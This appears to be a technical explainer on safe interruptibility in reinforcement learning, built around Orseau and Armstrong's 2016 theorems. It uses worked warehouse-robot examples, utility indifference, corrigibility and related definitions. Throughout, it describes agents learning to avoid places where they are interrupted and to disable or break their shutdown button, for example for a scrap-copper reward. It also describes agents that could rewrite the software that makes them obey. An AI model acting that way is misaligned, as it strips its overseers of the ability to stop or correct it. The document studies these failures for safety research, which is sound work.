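# Safe interruptibility theorems for reinforcement learning agents

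## What goes wrong when a learning agent is interrupted?

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It is safely interruptible if people can repeatedly stop or override it while it learns, and it still ends up behaving as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) formally defined this property and proved that a standard algorithm, Q-learning, already has it. They also proved that the related algorithm Sarsa lacks the property but gains it through a small change to its update rule. For an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, they proved a weaker version of the property.

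When an agent learns on the job under human supervision, the operator sometimes has to press a red button to stop it from damaging itself or its surroundings. Such a button is easy to build, but the agent also learns from being stopped, which usually reduces its reward. Over time it may learn to avoid situations in which people press the button, or to disable the button. If interruptions instead increase its reward, it can learn to provoke them.

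### States, actions and values

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that has two states, inside and outside. Inside, it can sort boxes and stay there, or go outside, which earns nothing. Outside, it can carry a box in, which earns 1. Suppose sorting earns 0.4 per step, less than carrying because it matters less to the owner. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the task is a Markov decision process (MDP).

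A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each would earn, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the robot's two obvious policies have the following totals.

- Sort forever: 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0
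- Go out and carry boxes forever: 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0 + 0.729 × 1 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74

So the robot should carry boxes, although it earns nothing on every second step.

A Q-value is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking a given action in a given state and then following some policy. If the robot acts as well as possible afterwards, going outside has a Q-value of 4.74, carrying a box in from outside has 5.26, and sorting has 4.66 (0.4 now plus 0.9 × 4.74 later). Going outside is only slightly better than sorting because a robot that sorts once and then goes out delays the better work by just one step. A small bias in the estimates can therefore reverse the order of the two actions.

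The robot starts without these numbers, so it keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action and corrects an entry every time it acts. The greedy policy always picks the action with the highest entry. If a purely greedy robot's first estimate for going outside is too low, it never goes outside and never corrects the estimate. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy policy, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and acts greedily the rest of the time. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the greedy action has probability 0.95 and the other has probability 0.05.

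### The Q-learning and Sarsa updates

Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in how they update the table. Both move the old entry a fraction α of the way towards a target, where α is the learning rate. The target is the reward r just received plus a discounted estimate of the value of the next state s′.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

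In the Q-learning rule, "max" is the highest entry among the actions available in s′. In the Sarsa rule, a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′. Sarsa is named after the data each update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the table holds 4.0 for carrying a box in, 4.0 for going outside and 3.0 for sorting, and α is 0.1. The robot carries a box in and earns 1. Once inside, it sorts, because its ε-greedy policy happens to pick the exploratory action.

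| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Entry used for the next state | 4.0 (going outside, the highest) | 3.0 (sorting, the action taken) |
| Target | 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7 |
| New entry for carrying | 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 4.06 | 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 3.97 |

The same experience raises the entry under Q-learning and lowers it under Sarsa. Q-learning's target assumes that the robot acts greedily from the next state onwards, whatever it actually does. This is called off-policy learning, because the robot learns the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa learns on-policy, which means it estimates the value of the policy the robot is following, including its random moves. Its target therefore includes the exploratory detour. If the robot had gone straight back outside in the example, both rules would have produced 4.06. Under standard conditions, both lead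 to the best policy if the random moves become rarer over time, but slowly enough that the robot keeps trying everything.

### The robot in the rain

It rains half the time at the warehouse. When the robot is out in the rain, a human quickly shuts it down and carries it back inside, and the robot gets no reward for the trip. Always going out for boxes now earns a reward of 1 on only half the trips, so the value of that policy drops to 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.37, while the value of sorting stays at 4.0.

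The values in the table change one update at a time. Suppose a robot has already learned the correct values for dry weather. While outside, it chooses to carry a box, but the human shuts it down, so it earns 0 and ends up back inside. The target for carrying is then 0 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26, and with α = 0.1 the entry falls from 5.26 to 5.16. Dry trips raise it again, but not all the way. In the long run, the estimate for going outside settles at about 3.69, below the 4.0 for sorting, so the robot stays indoors.

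Q-learning does not prevent this. The data include shutdown as a possible outcome of trying to carry a box, so both algorithms learn that carrying has become a poor choice. Staying inside is the correct solution to the task the robot experiences, but not to the task the owner intended, in which the boxes outside matter more and the rescue from the rain plays no part. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the agent treating interventions as part of the task, when they should be external to it.

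Staying indoors is a mild failure. A worse one is possible if the robot can also permanently disable its shutdown button. Disabling the button earns no reward itself, but it could lead to more total reward than staying indoors.

| Behaviour | Value if nobody interrupts | Value with a shutdown on half the trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always sort | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Always go out for boxes | 4.74 | 2.37 |
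| Disable the button, then go out for boxes | 4.26 | 4.26 |

A robot that counts shutdowns as part of its task does best by disabling the button, because its discounted reward is 4.26 if it does and 4.00 if it doesn't. It needs no wish to survive or dislike of its operators to do this. A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to disable the button, since spending a step on it would lower the discounted reward it expects from 4.74 to 4.26. Orseau and Armstrong therefore aim for this second kind of behaviour, even though it ignores future interruptions.

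The sorting reward of 0.4 used here replaces the 0.6 in the copy of the paper on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. With 0.6, the example fails if carrying a box brings the robot back inside, as the paper's description of the task suggests. The robot then earns 1 on every second step, an average of 0.5 per step, so sorting is better at any discount factor, with or without interruptions. At γ = 0.9, sorting is worth 6.0 and carrying without interruptions is worth 4.74. A reward of 0.6 works if the robot can stay outside and collect 1 at every step, because carrying is then worth 9.0 without interruptions and about 3.1 with them. If each delivery ends indoors, any sorting reward between roughly 0.24 and 0.47 makes carrying better without interruptions and sorting better with them at γ = 0.9. If 0.6 is an error, it affects only the example and not the theorems.

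Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer got the reward function right. In practice it is often wrong, and they mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. They ask only how to keep human interventions during learning from biasing the agent's behaviour when the reward is correct. They warn that trying to fix this by discarding the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is likely to introduce another bias.

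### Earlier answers: paying the agent for what it loses

The question predates the 2016 paper and began with agents much more capable than a warehouse robot. Armstrong's technical report *Utility indifference* (2010, though the 2016 paper lists it as 2015) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a person with a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of defection. The detonator is little help against a sufficiently clever AI, which has every reason to seize control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

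*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues, calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. The paper examines utility functions meant to make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a motive to interfere with the pressing. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes a related conflict. An agent that is still learning its values from people also acts on its current values, so it has a motive to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong argued that an "indifferent" agent avoids this.

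These proposals use a compensatory reward, which *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) later expressed in one formula. Suppose an agent has reward function R₀ and follows policy π₀, and its operators want to switch it to reward function R₁ and policy π₁. The agent has no reason to resist or cause the switch if it receives a compensatory reward of V(R₀|π₀) − V(R₁|π₁), the difference between the value it expects without the switch and the value it expects with it.

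When the robot is outside in the rain with a box at hand, its expected return is 5.26 if it carries on and 4.26 if the human shuts it down. The compensating reward is therefore 1.0, the same as the reward for the lost box. Adding it raises the target in the update above to 5.26, so the entry does not change. The amount has to be right, because a compensating reward of 1.5 would make a rainy trip earn more than a dry one and give the robot an incentive to seek out rain.

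*Indifference utility functions* considers an AI whose goal switches from utility function u to utility function v when someone presses a button, with a small chance ε that the switch fails. If the switch succeeds, the AI receives v plus a constant C. C is the expected value of u given a press and a failed switch, minus the expected value of v given a press and a successful switch. For example, if the AI expects 10 units of u when the switch fails and 7 units of v when it succeeds, C is 3. Once someone has pressed the button, the AI then expects 10 whether or not the switch succeeds.

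Orseau and Armstrong describe the compensatory reward as a first attempt at the problem, which removes the bias from a single interruption. They study an agent that people interrupt repeatedly while it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, compared the work with earlier papers on utility indifference when it announced the new paper. Utility indifference and interruptibility each formalise one piece of corrigibility. MIRI explained that utility indifference concerns agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals, while interruptibility concerns agents that are indifferent to changes in their policies, that is, to people intervening in their everyday activities.

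### Changing what the agent does

The central idea of the 2016 paper is to change the agent's behaviour temporarily while leaving its observations and rewards alone. During an interruption, the agent follows a different policy, which Orseau and Armstrong call the interruption policy. This policy might make a robot step back from a cliff edge or stop moving. To the agent, this behaviour then looks like its own "decision".

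In the warehouse, this means giving the robot a second action outside, "return empty-handed", which earns 0 and leads back inside. When it rains, the human's signal makes the robot take that action, so nobody carries it inside. The robot ends up in the same place with the same reward of 0, but the update now changes a different entry in the table. Returning empty-handed gets the value 4.26, which is accurate. The entry for carrying a box stays at 5.26 without any extra reward, because the robot did not try to carry one.

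Orseau and Armstrong say that this solves half of the problem. The other half lies in the learning rule, which updates the value of the robot's previous step, leaving the warehouse. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, so the target is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 whether or not it rains. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot took. In the rain that was the forced return, so the target is 0.9 × 4.26 = 3.84, and going outside starts to look worse than sorting again.

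## What does it mean for an agent to be safely interruptible?

Proving that an algorithm is safe to interrupt in any task, not just in the warehouse, requires a general description of an interruption and a standard for judging what the agent has learned. Orseau and Armstrong define both in terms of policies, so the task itself never changes.

### The parts of an interruption

The definition covers agents far more general than a robot with two states. At each time step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which includes its reward. Both the agent's policy and the response of the environment μ may depend on the whole history h of actions and observations.

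An interruption has three components. The initiation function I assigns each history a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or an operator sends a certain signal by remote control, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy from the warehouse example is written π^INT. The compliance probability θ_t is an upper bound on the probability that an interruption called for at time t takes effect.

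An interruption takes effect with probability θ_t · I(h), independently at each step. Otherwise the agent follows its base policy π, the policy it uses when nobody interrupts it. The resulting mixture is the interruptible policy INT^θ(π), which picks action a after history h with probability

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t · I(h) · π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Suppose the warehouse robot is out in the rain, the operator sends the signal (so I = 1), and θ_t is 0.9. The interruption policy always returns empty-handed. The base policy is ε-greedy and carries a box with probability 0.95. So the robot carries a box with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and returns empty-handed with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. In dry weather, I is 0 and the robot follows its base policy.

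Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I belong to the agent and not to the environment. Both describe how the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, so θ_t is the chance that the agent obeys, not the chance that someone presses it. The designers can therefore choose θ_t without a model of the operators. They also choose which signals count, because not just anyone should be able to interrupt the agent at any time. The proofs require θ_t to stay below 1 while the agent learns, because an agent that always obeyed in some state might never try its other actions there.

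In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) later generalised this scheme to cases where the executed action can depend in any way on the state and the agent's policy.

### Two candidates for the best policy

An interruptible agent with base policy π earns the reward of INT^θ(π). The int-optimal policy is the base policy that maximizes this reward, so it seems a natural choice. The optimal policy π^μ instead maximizes reward in environment μ when nobody interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong use a very small example to show how much the two can differ.

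The example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state s1, action a earns a reward of 1 and leads to s2, while action b earns 0.9 and leads back to s1. In state s2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in s2, where they force the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, an agent that always takes a earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. An agent that always takes b in s1 earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The optimal policy is therefore to take a.

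Suppose that θ is constant and both actions in s2 lead back to s1. Let V1 and V2 be the values of the two states for an agent whose base policy always takes a.

V1 = 1 + 0.5 · V2

V2 = (1 − θ) · 1 + θ · 0 + 0.5 · V1

Substituting the second line into the first gives V1 = 1.5 − 0.5θ + 0.25 · V1, so V1 = 2 − 2θ/3. Always taking b in s1 has value 1.8 for every θ, because the agent then never reaches the state where interruptions happen.

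| θ | Always take a | Always take b in s1 | Int-optimal choice in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | a |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | either |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.80 | b |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.80 | b |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.80 | b |

The int-optimal choice switches at θ = 0.3. Above that, the agent does better by giving up 0.1 of reward per step to avoid s2. The button still works, but the agent never goes where anyone would use it. Similarly, the robot stays indoors to avoid being shut down in the rain.

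Orseau and Armstrong reach the same conclusion with a rougher calculation. If θ is at least 0.5, always taking a is worth less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. The first term is the reward in s1, the second is the discounted reward in s2 with an even chance of an interruption, and the third assumes a full reward of 1 at every later step. This bound overestimates the value because it leaves out all later interruptions, but it is still below 1.8. It also holds wherever the actions in s2 lead and however θ changes, as long as θ stays at or above 0.5.

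### Comparing policies from the same point

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn the optimal policy, so they need to measure how close it has come. Comparing total rewards from the first step would be unfair because interruptions give the agent a different history from the one it would otherwise have had. In a general environment, the agent may also have made mistakes it cannot undo.

The solution is the extension value V_t(π, π′), the value of following π′ from time t onwards after π has generated the history before t. For example, after a robot has spent a week being interrupted, V_t can measure how much reward the best possible policy would earn from the robot's present position, and how much the robot's own base policy would earn.

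The standard of success comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, who asked what a learner can achieve when it could be in any environment from a very large class. At each time t, the agent's shortfall is V_t(π, π^μ) − V_t(π, π), the amount it loses by continuing with its own policy instead of switching to the best one. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal (SAO) if the shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal (WAO) if the average shortfall over time does:

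(1/t) · Σ [V_k(π, π^μ) − V_k(π, π)] → 0, summing over k = 1, …, t

Orseau and Armstrong require these limits to hold with probability 1.

For example, suppose an agent has a shortfall of 0.5 at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and none at other steps. By step 10,000 this has happened 100 times, so the average shortfall is 0.005. The average keeps falling towards zero, so the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because the shortfall keeps returning to 0.5.

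Lattimore and Hutter, who consider policies that choose a definite action after each history, explain that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, whereas a weakly optimal one may explore forever, but less and less often. An agent that randomises can be strongly optimal and still explore occasionally, because values are expectations. If its chance of a random move shrinks to zero, so does the expected loss from those moves. The weak version is needed for universal agents, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable.

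With interruptions, we have to distinguish the policy that produced the history from the policy being evaluated. In V_t(π, π̂), π generates the history and π̂ takes over. Orseau and Armstrong call π̂ an asymptotically optimal extension of π if V_t(π, π^μ) − V_t(π, π̂) goes to zero. The weak version requires this only on average.

### The definition

A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there exists a sequence θ_t tending to 1 such that π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT^θ(π). In the strong version, this means that

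V_t(INT^θ(π), π^μ) − V_t(INT^θ(π), π) → 0

The agent runs with interruptions until time t. The definition then compares its base policy with the best policy available from that point, given the same interrupted history and assuming nobody interrupts the agent again. The difference in their expected future reward must go to zero as t grows. The definition therefore doesn't require the agent to earn much reward while people keep interrupting it.

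The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters. The condition has to hold for every I and π^INT, including foolish or hostile choices of them, such as an operator driving the robot in circles all day or stopping it whenever it is about to succeed. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes safely interruptible agents as able to learn even when someone constantly interrupts them in the worst possible manner.

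The sequence θ_t is chosen after I and π^INT, so it may depend on them. Orseau and Armstrong require only one suitable sequence for each interruption scheme. A stricter definition could require a single sequence that works for all schemes, or require every sequence tending to 1 to work. The sequence can't depend on the environment, though, because an asymptotically optimal extension has to succeed in every environment of the class. The designers may know how they will interrupt the agent without knowing in advance which environment it will be learning about.

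Without the requirement that θ_t tends to 1, the definition would be trivial. Setting θ_t = 0 forever would make INT^θ(π) identical to π, so any agent that learns well would count as safely interruptible by ignoring every interruption.

### The optimal policy qualifies and the int-optimal policy does not

Orseau and Armstrong first check the definition on an agent that has nothing left to learn. Their Theorem 7 concerns the optimal policy π^μ in a class that contains only the environment μ. The policy is strongly safely interruptible there, for any I, π^INT and θ. To prove it, put π^μ in place of π in the definition:

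V_t(INT^θ(π^μ), π^μ) − V_t(INT^θ(π^μ), π^μ) = 0

The two terms are equal, so the shortfall is zero at every step, not just in the limit. The result holds even if θ is 1 from the start.

This suggests that a simple way to build an interruptible agent is to train it without interruptions until it has found the optimal policy, and only then add the interruption operator. The problem is harder when the agent keeps learning, perhaps because its environment keeps changing, while people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong use "safe interruptibility" for this case.

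Theorem 8 shows that the int-optimal policy is not even weakly safely interruptible in general. The property must hold for every I and π^INT, so a single pair for which no sequence θ_t works is a counterexample. The two-state example provides such a pair, where I is 1 in s2 and 0 in s1, and the interruption policy always takes b.

Any sequence θ that tends to 1 eventually stays above 0.5. From then on, always taking a is worth less than 1.75, so the int-optimal agent takes b in s1 and stays there, never returning to s2 or being interrupted again. At every later step, the optimal policy would be worth 2 from there, while the agent's own base policy is worth 1.8. The shortfall is therefore 0.2 at each of these steps, and its average also tends to 0.2. This holds for every θ that tends to 1, so choosing a different sequence doesn't help.

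A safely interruptible agent can earn less reward than other agents if the interruptions continue. In the two-state example with θ = 1, it keeps taking a and earns 1.33, while an agent that avoids s2 earns 1.8. Orseau and Armstrong accept this loss because taking a keeps the agent in situations where people can still interrupt it.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition concerns only behaviour in the limit, so no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. A warehouse robot that permanently disables its button on the first step and then follows the best available policy has zero shortfall from the second step on, whatever I, π^INT and θ are, so it qualifies as strongly safely interruptible. Lattimore and Hutter noticed the same feature of asymptotic optimality. An agent that enters a "hell" state it cannot escape counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from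 there. They consider this unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage to the button.

Even in the limit, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to keep the button working. In the warehouse, a robot that ignores future interruptions leaves the button alone only because disabling it wastes a step. Suppose the reward function gives a single bonus of 0.5 for scrap copper, which the robot can get by breaking the button. Breaking it and then carrying boxes is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.76, slightly more than the 4.74 for carrying boxes immediately. The optimal policy without interruptions now breaks the button, and an agent that meets the definition must learn to do the same. Corrigibility is much more demanding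 because it requires the agent to cooperate with correction.

A wrong reward function causes a different problem. Suppose rain slowly corrodes the robot, and the designer forgot to subtract the cost of repairs from its reward. Even if an operator calls it in every time it rains, a safely interruptible robot never learns to come in on its own. Its base policy still converges on going out in all weathers, so the operator has to keep interrupting it for as long as it runs. By design, the agent cannot learn anything from interruptions that would change its final behaviour, including lessons the operator would like it to learn.

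Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge a gap in their approach when the agent can foresee interruptions. An operator might stop it for an hour every night at 2 am, or warn it that a stop is coming. People would then want it to prepare, for instance by finishing a delivery or putting down a fragile load, but an agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to do so. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may require a completely different solution.

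### Other definitions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents, states the goal informally as designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". An agent can satisfy the formal definition without meeting this goal, as the robot that breaks its button for the copper does, because breaking the button prevents all future interruptions. The experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* used a measure that was easier to compute than the 2016 definition. A footnote calls this measure an imperfect approximation, which can fail if the agent happens to know in advance whether someone will interrupt it.

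While the 2016 paper was still under review, Armstrong posted *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016), a short note that draws much the same line between goals and policies as MIRI did later. In the note, corrigibility requires that the agent want neither to avoid nor to trigger changes to its values, while interruptibility requires only that its policy converge to the right one, so an agent can be interruptible without being corrigible.

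The note also describes a weaker notion, μ-interruptibility, for agents that can safely change policy once they have learned enough to identify the true environment or the ideal policy for it. This is close to the situation in Theorem 7, where the agent already has the optimal policy before the interruptions begin. Armstrong thought the main insight was that it is generally not too hard to find a method that suits any particular agent.

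El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted a definition of safe interruptibility that covers several agents learning at once, and they illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind him. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops intervening even though nobody has changed his controls. They argue that giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this, because the cars also learn from each other's interruptions.

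With several learners, the 2016 standard of success is hard to apply. What counts as optimal for one agent depends on what the others do, and there is generally no guarantee that they will settle into an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop optimality from the definition. Applied to a single agent, their dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions, which must hold for every I and π^INT:

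- Some sequence θ_t tending to 1 still lets the agent try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current table of Q-values, the state and the executed action, the probability distribution of the next table does not depend on θ.

The second condition applies to each update, so a learning rule can violate it long before learning has finished. Suppose the robot has the correct dry-weather values in its table and a learning rate of 0.1, and has just gone outside into the rain, where its base policy would carry a box. Under Q-learning, the entry for going outside stays at 4.74 whatever θ is. Under Sarsa, it drops to 4.65 with probability θ, which violates the condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if neither the update formula nor the data it uses depends on θ once the state, action and table are fixed. They prove that a single agent with a neutral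 rule satisfies their definition if it explores enough.

Neither definition implies the other. A rule that never changes the table satisfies El Mhamdi and colleagues' second condition, and random exploration can satisfy the first, even though the agent learns nothing. Orseau and Armstrong's definition excludes such an agent unless its fixed table happens to give the best behaviour. Conversely, an agent that has the optimal policy from the start and never explores satisfies Orseau and Armstrong's definition by Theorem 7, but fails El Mhamdi and colleagues' exploration condition.

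Interruptions can also affect what agents learn even when each update is independent of them. They push an agent into some states more than others, so it updates the values for those states more often. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that if there are several equilibria, this can make the agents more likely to reach one of them. A single Q-learning agent in a Markov decision process has only one set of values to converge to, so this matters mainly when several agents adapt to each other.

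The word "interruptibility" is also used more broadly to cover the stopping mechanism. El Mhamdi and colleagues saw no technical challenge in the switch itself, but recent work on AI agents pays it more attention. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Orseau and Armstrong when they call for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers safely stop an agent's individual actions or its entire run. They also want overseers to be able to track and stop work the agent has delegated to other agents, and to resume safely if the interruption turns out to have been unnecessary. Guidance for companies that deploy AI agents often adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanism.

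An agent can be interruptible in this broader sense and still fail the 2016 definition. The operators of the robot that stays indoors may have a tamper-proof switch that works every time, but the robot has learned to avoid the only place where they use it. Conversely, an agent could meet the 2016 definition and still be able to rewrite the part of its software that makes it obey. The definition treats the compliance probability θ_t as a fixed sequence that the designers choose, so it cannot represent the agent taking an action that lowers it.

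## Why is Q-learning safely interruptible without any change?

Q-learning meets the definition with its standard update rule. In Theorem 14, Orseau and Armstrong consider a Q-learning agent with an ε-greedy base policy whose ε shrinks to zero. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, and θ_t tends to 1 in every state, then its base policy is strongly safely interruptible.

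The proof is only four sentences long because it relies on a convergence theorem from the early 1990s. Orseau and Armstrong add the observation that the theorem still applies when the agent is interrupted. An interruption affects which action the agent takes, but Q-learning updates the entry for that action the same way no matter who chose it.

### One update across an interruption

The earlier two-state example has a discount factor of 0.5, and both actions in s2 lead back to s1. Action a earns 1 in either state. Action b earns 0.9 for staying in s1 and 0 in s2, where interruptions force the agent to take b.

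Suppose the agent is partway through learning, with a learning rate of 0.1. It takes action a in state s1, earns 1 and arrives in s2. The highest Q-value in s2 is 1.40, so the target for a is 1 + 0.5 × 1.40 = 1.70. An operator then interrupts the agent and makes it take action b, which earns 0 and returns it to s1. The highest Q-value in s1 is 1.80, so the target for b is 0 + 0.5 × 1.80 = 0.90.

| Entry | Correct value without interruptions | Before | After both steps |
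|---|---|---|---|
| a in s1 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| b in s1 | 1.9 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| a in s2 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| b in s2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The update for the forced action uses its real reward and next state. The update for the step into s2 uses the entry for a, the best action there, although the agent is forced to take b. Without the interruption, the agent would probably have taken a in s2. The target would have been 1 + 0.5 × 1.80 = 1.90, and the entry for a in s2 would have risen to 1.45. The interruption therefore changed which entry the agent corrected, but either correction moves its entry in the right direction.

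Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility* (2017) describes the method differently, as updating a model-based agent after an interruption "as if the agent had received exactly its expected reward". But Q-learning builds no model of its environment, and Theorem 14 requires no change to the reward. The description better fits Armstrong's compensatory reward, and the entry names his work on utility indifference as the inspiration.

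In the warehouse, the entry for returning empty-handed settles at the correct value of 4.26. If the designers instead credited that action with the 5.26 that the robot expected from carrying a box, returning empty-handed would look as good as carrying, and the robot would have no reason to pick up boxes even in dry weather.

### The values Q-learning converges to

A single target depends on chance, because the same action can lead to different states. The average target for taking action a in state s defines the Bellman optimality operator H, which turns one table q into another:

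(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max q(s′, ·)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward, and E averages over the possible next states s′. In the two-state example, repeatedly applying H to a table of zeros gives these values:

| Applications of H | a in s1 | b in s1 | a in s2 | b in s2 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
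| 3 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The largest error halves each time because γ is 0.5. In general, H multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The limit, written Q*, is called the fixed point because it is the only table that H leaves unchanged. It contains the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally and is never interrupted.

The operator H depends only on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and it takes the maximum over all actions, including those an interruption would prevent. The compliance probability θ, the initiation function I and the interruption policy π^INT do not appear in it. Interruptions therefore leave H unchanged as long as they change the agent's policy and not its environment. If a human carries the robot in from the rain, r and the probabilities of s′ change, and so does the fixed point.

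In the copy of the paper on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the operator in Lemma 13 has no γ, which must be a misprint. Without γ, the best value in s1 would have to be 1 more than the best value in s2, and the best value in s2 would have to be 1 more than the best value in s1. No finite numbers satisfy both conditions. Orseau and Armstrong include γ in their Q-learning update and in their operator for Sarsa. One of the papers they cite for the lemma, *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000), also includes it in the corresponding equation. With γ restored, the proof works as intended.

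### What the theorem assumes

Orseau and Armstrong's Assumption 9 lists the conditions for convergence. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other in finite time. Otherwise, one bad move could cut the agent off from states it still needs to learn about. Rewards must be bounded, which also keeps the Q-values bounded. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.5, no correct Q-value can be above 2.

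The remaining conditions concern the learning rate α_t(s, a), which can differ between entries of the table. For every entry,

Σ α_t(s, a) = ∞ and Σ α_t(s, a)² < ∞

A rate of 1/n for the nth update of an entry satisfies both conditions. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the sum of squares 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64. If the rates shrink too quickly, learning stops before the entry reaches its correct value. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the entry's initial error would remain even if every target were correct. If the rate stays constant, random variation never averages out. At a constant rate of 0.1, for example, an entry that estimates the average of a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

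The learning rate counts as zero whenever the agent doesn't update the entry, so the first sum can be infinite only if the agent updates every entry infinitely often. Interruptions make this harder. In the two-state example, the agent can try action a in state s2 only when an interruption fails to take effect, which happens less and less often as θ_t approaches 1.

Trying the action infinitely often is still not enough if the learning rate depends on the time step. Suppose that θ_t = 1 − 1/√t and the learning rate is 1/t for all entries. The agent tries a in s2 infinitely often, but the expected sum of the learning rates for that entry is less than 1 + 1/2^1.5 + 1/3^1.5 + …, or about 2.6. Because the sum is finite, the entry may never lose all of its initial error. If the entry stays below 1.6, the agent comes to prefer b in s1 and so avoids the state where people interrupt it.

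This is consistent with Theorem 14, which assumes that the sum is infinite, but designers have to choose the learning rate and the compliance probability together. A rate of 1/n for the nth update of each entry avoids the problem, because the rate then falls only when the agent updates that entry.

### Why the noisy updates converge

Q-learning never computes H, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. It sees only one reward and one next state at a time. To prove that the estimates still converge to Q*, Orseau and Armstrong rely on a general result about random processes, their Lemma 12. It concerns a set of errors Δ_t(x) that change according to

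Δ_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) · Δ_t(x) + α_t(x) · F_t(x)

Each step replaces a fraction α of an old error with a new, random quantity F. The errors converge to zero with probability 1 if all of the following hold:

- There are finitely many x.
- The learning rates are between 0 and 1 and satisfy the two conditions on their sums.
- Given the past, the expected size of F_t is at most γ‖Δ_t‖ + c_t, where ‖Δ_t‖ is the largest current error, γ is below 1 and c_t tends to zero.
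- The variance of F_t is at most C(1 + ‖Δ_t‖)² for some constant C.

To apply the lemma to Q-learning, let x be a pair of state and action, and let Δ_t be the error Q_t − Q*. Subtracting Q*(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives exactly the process above, with

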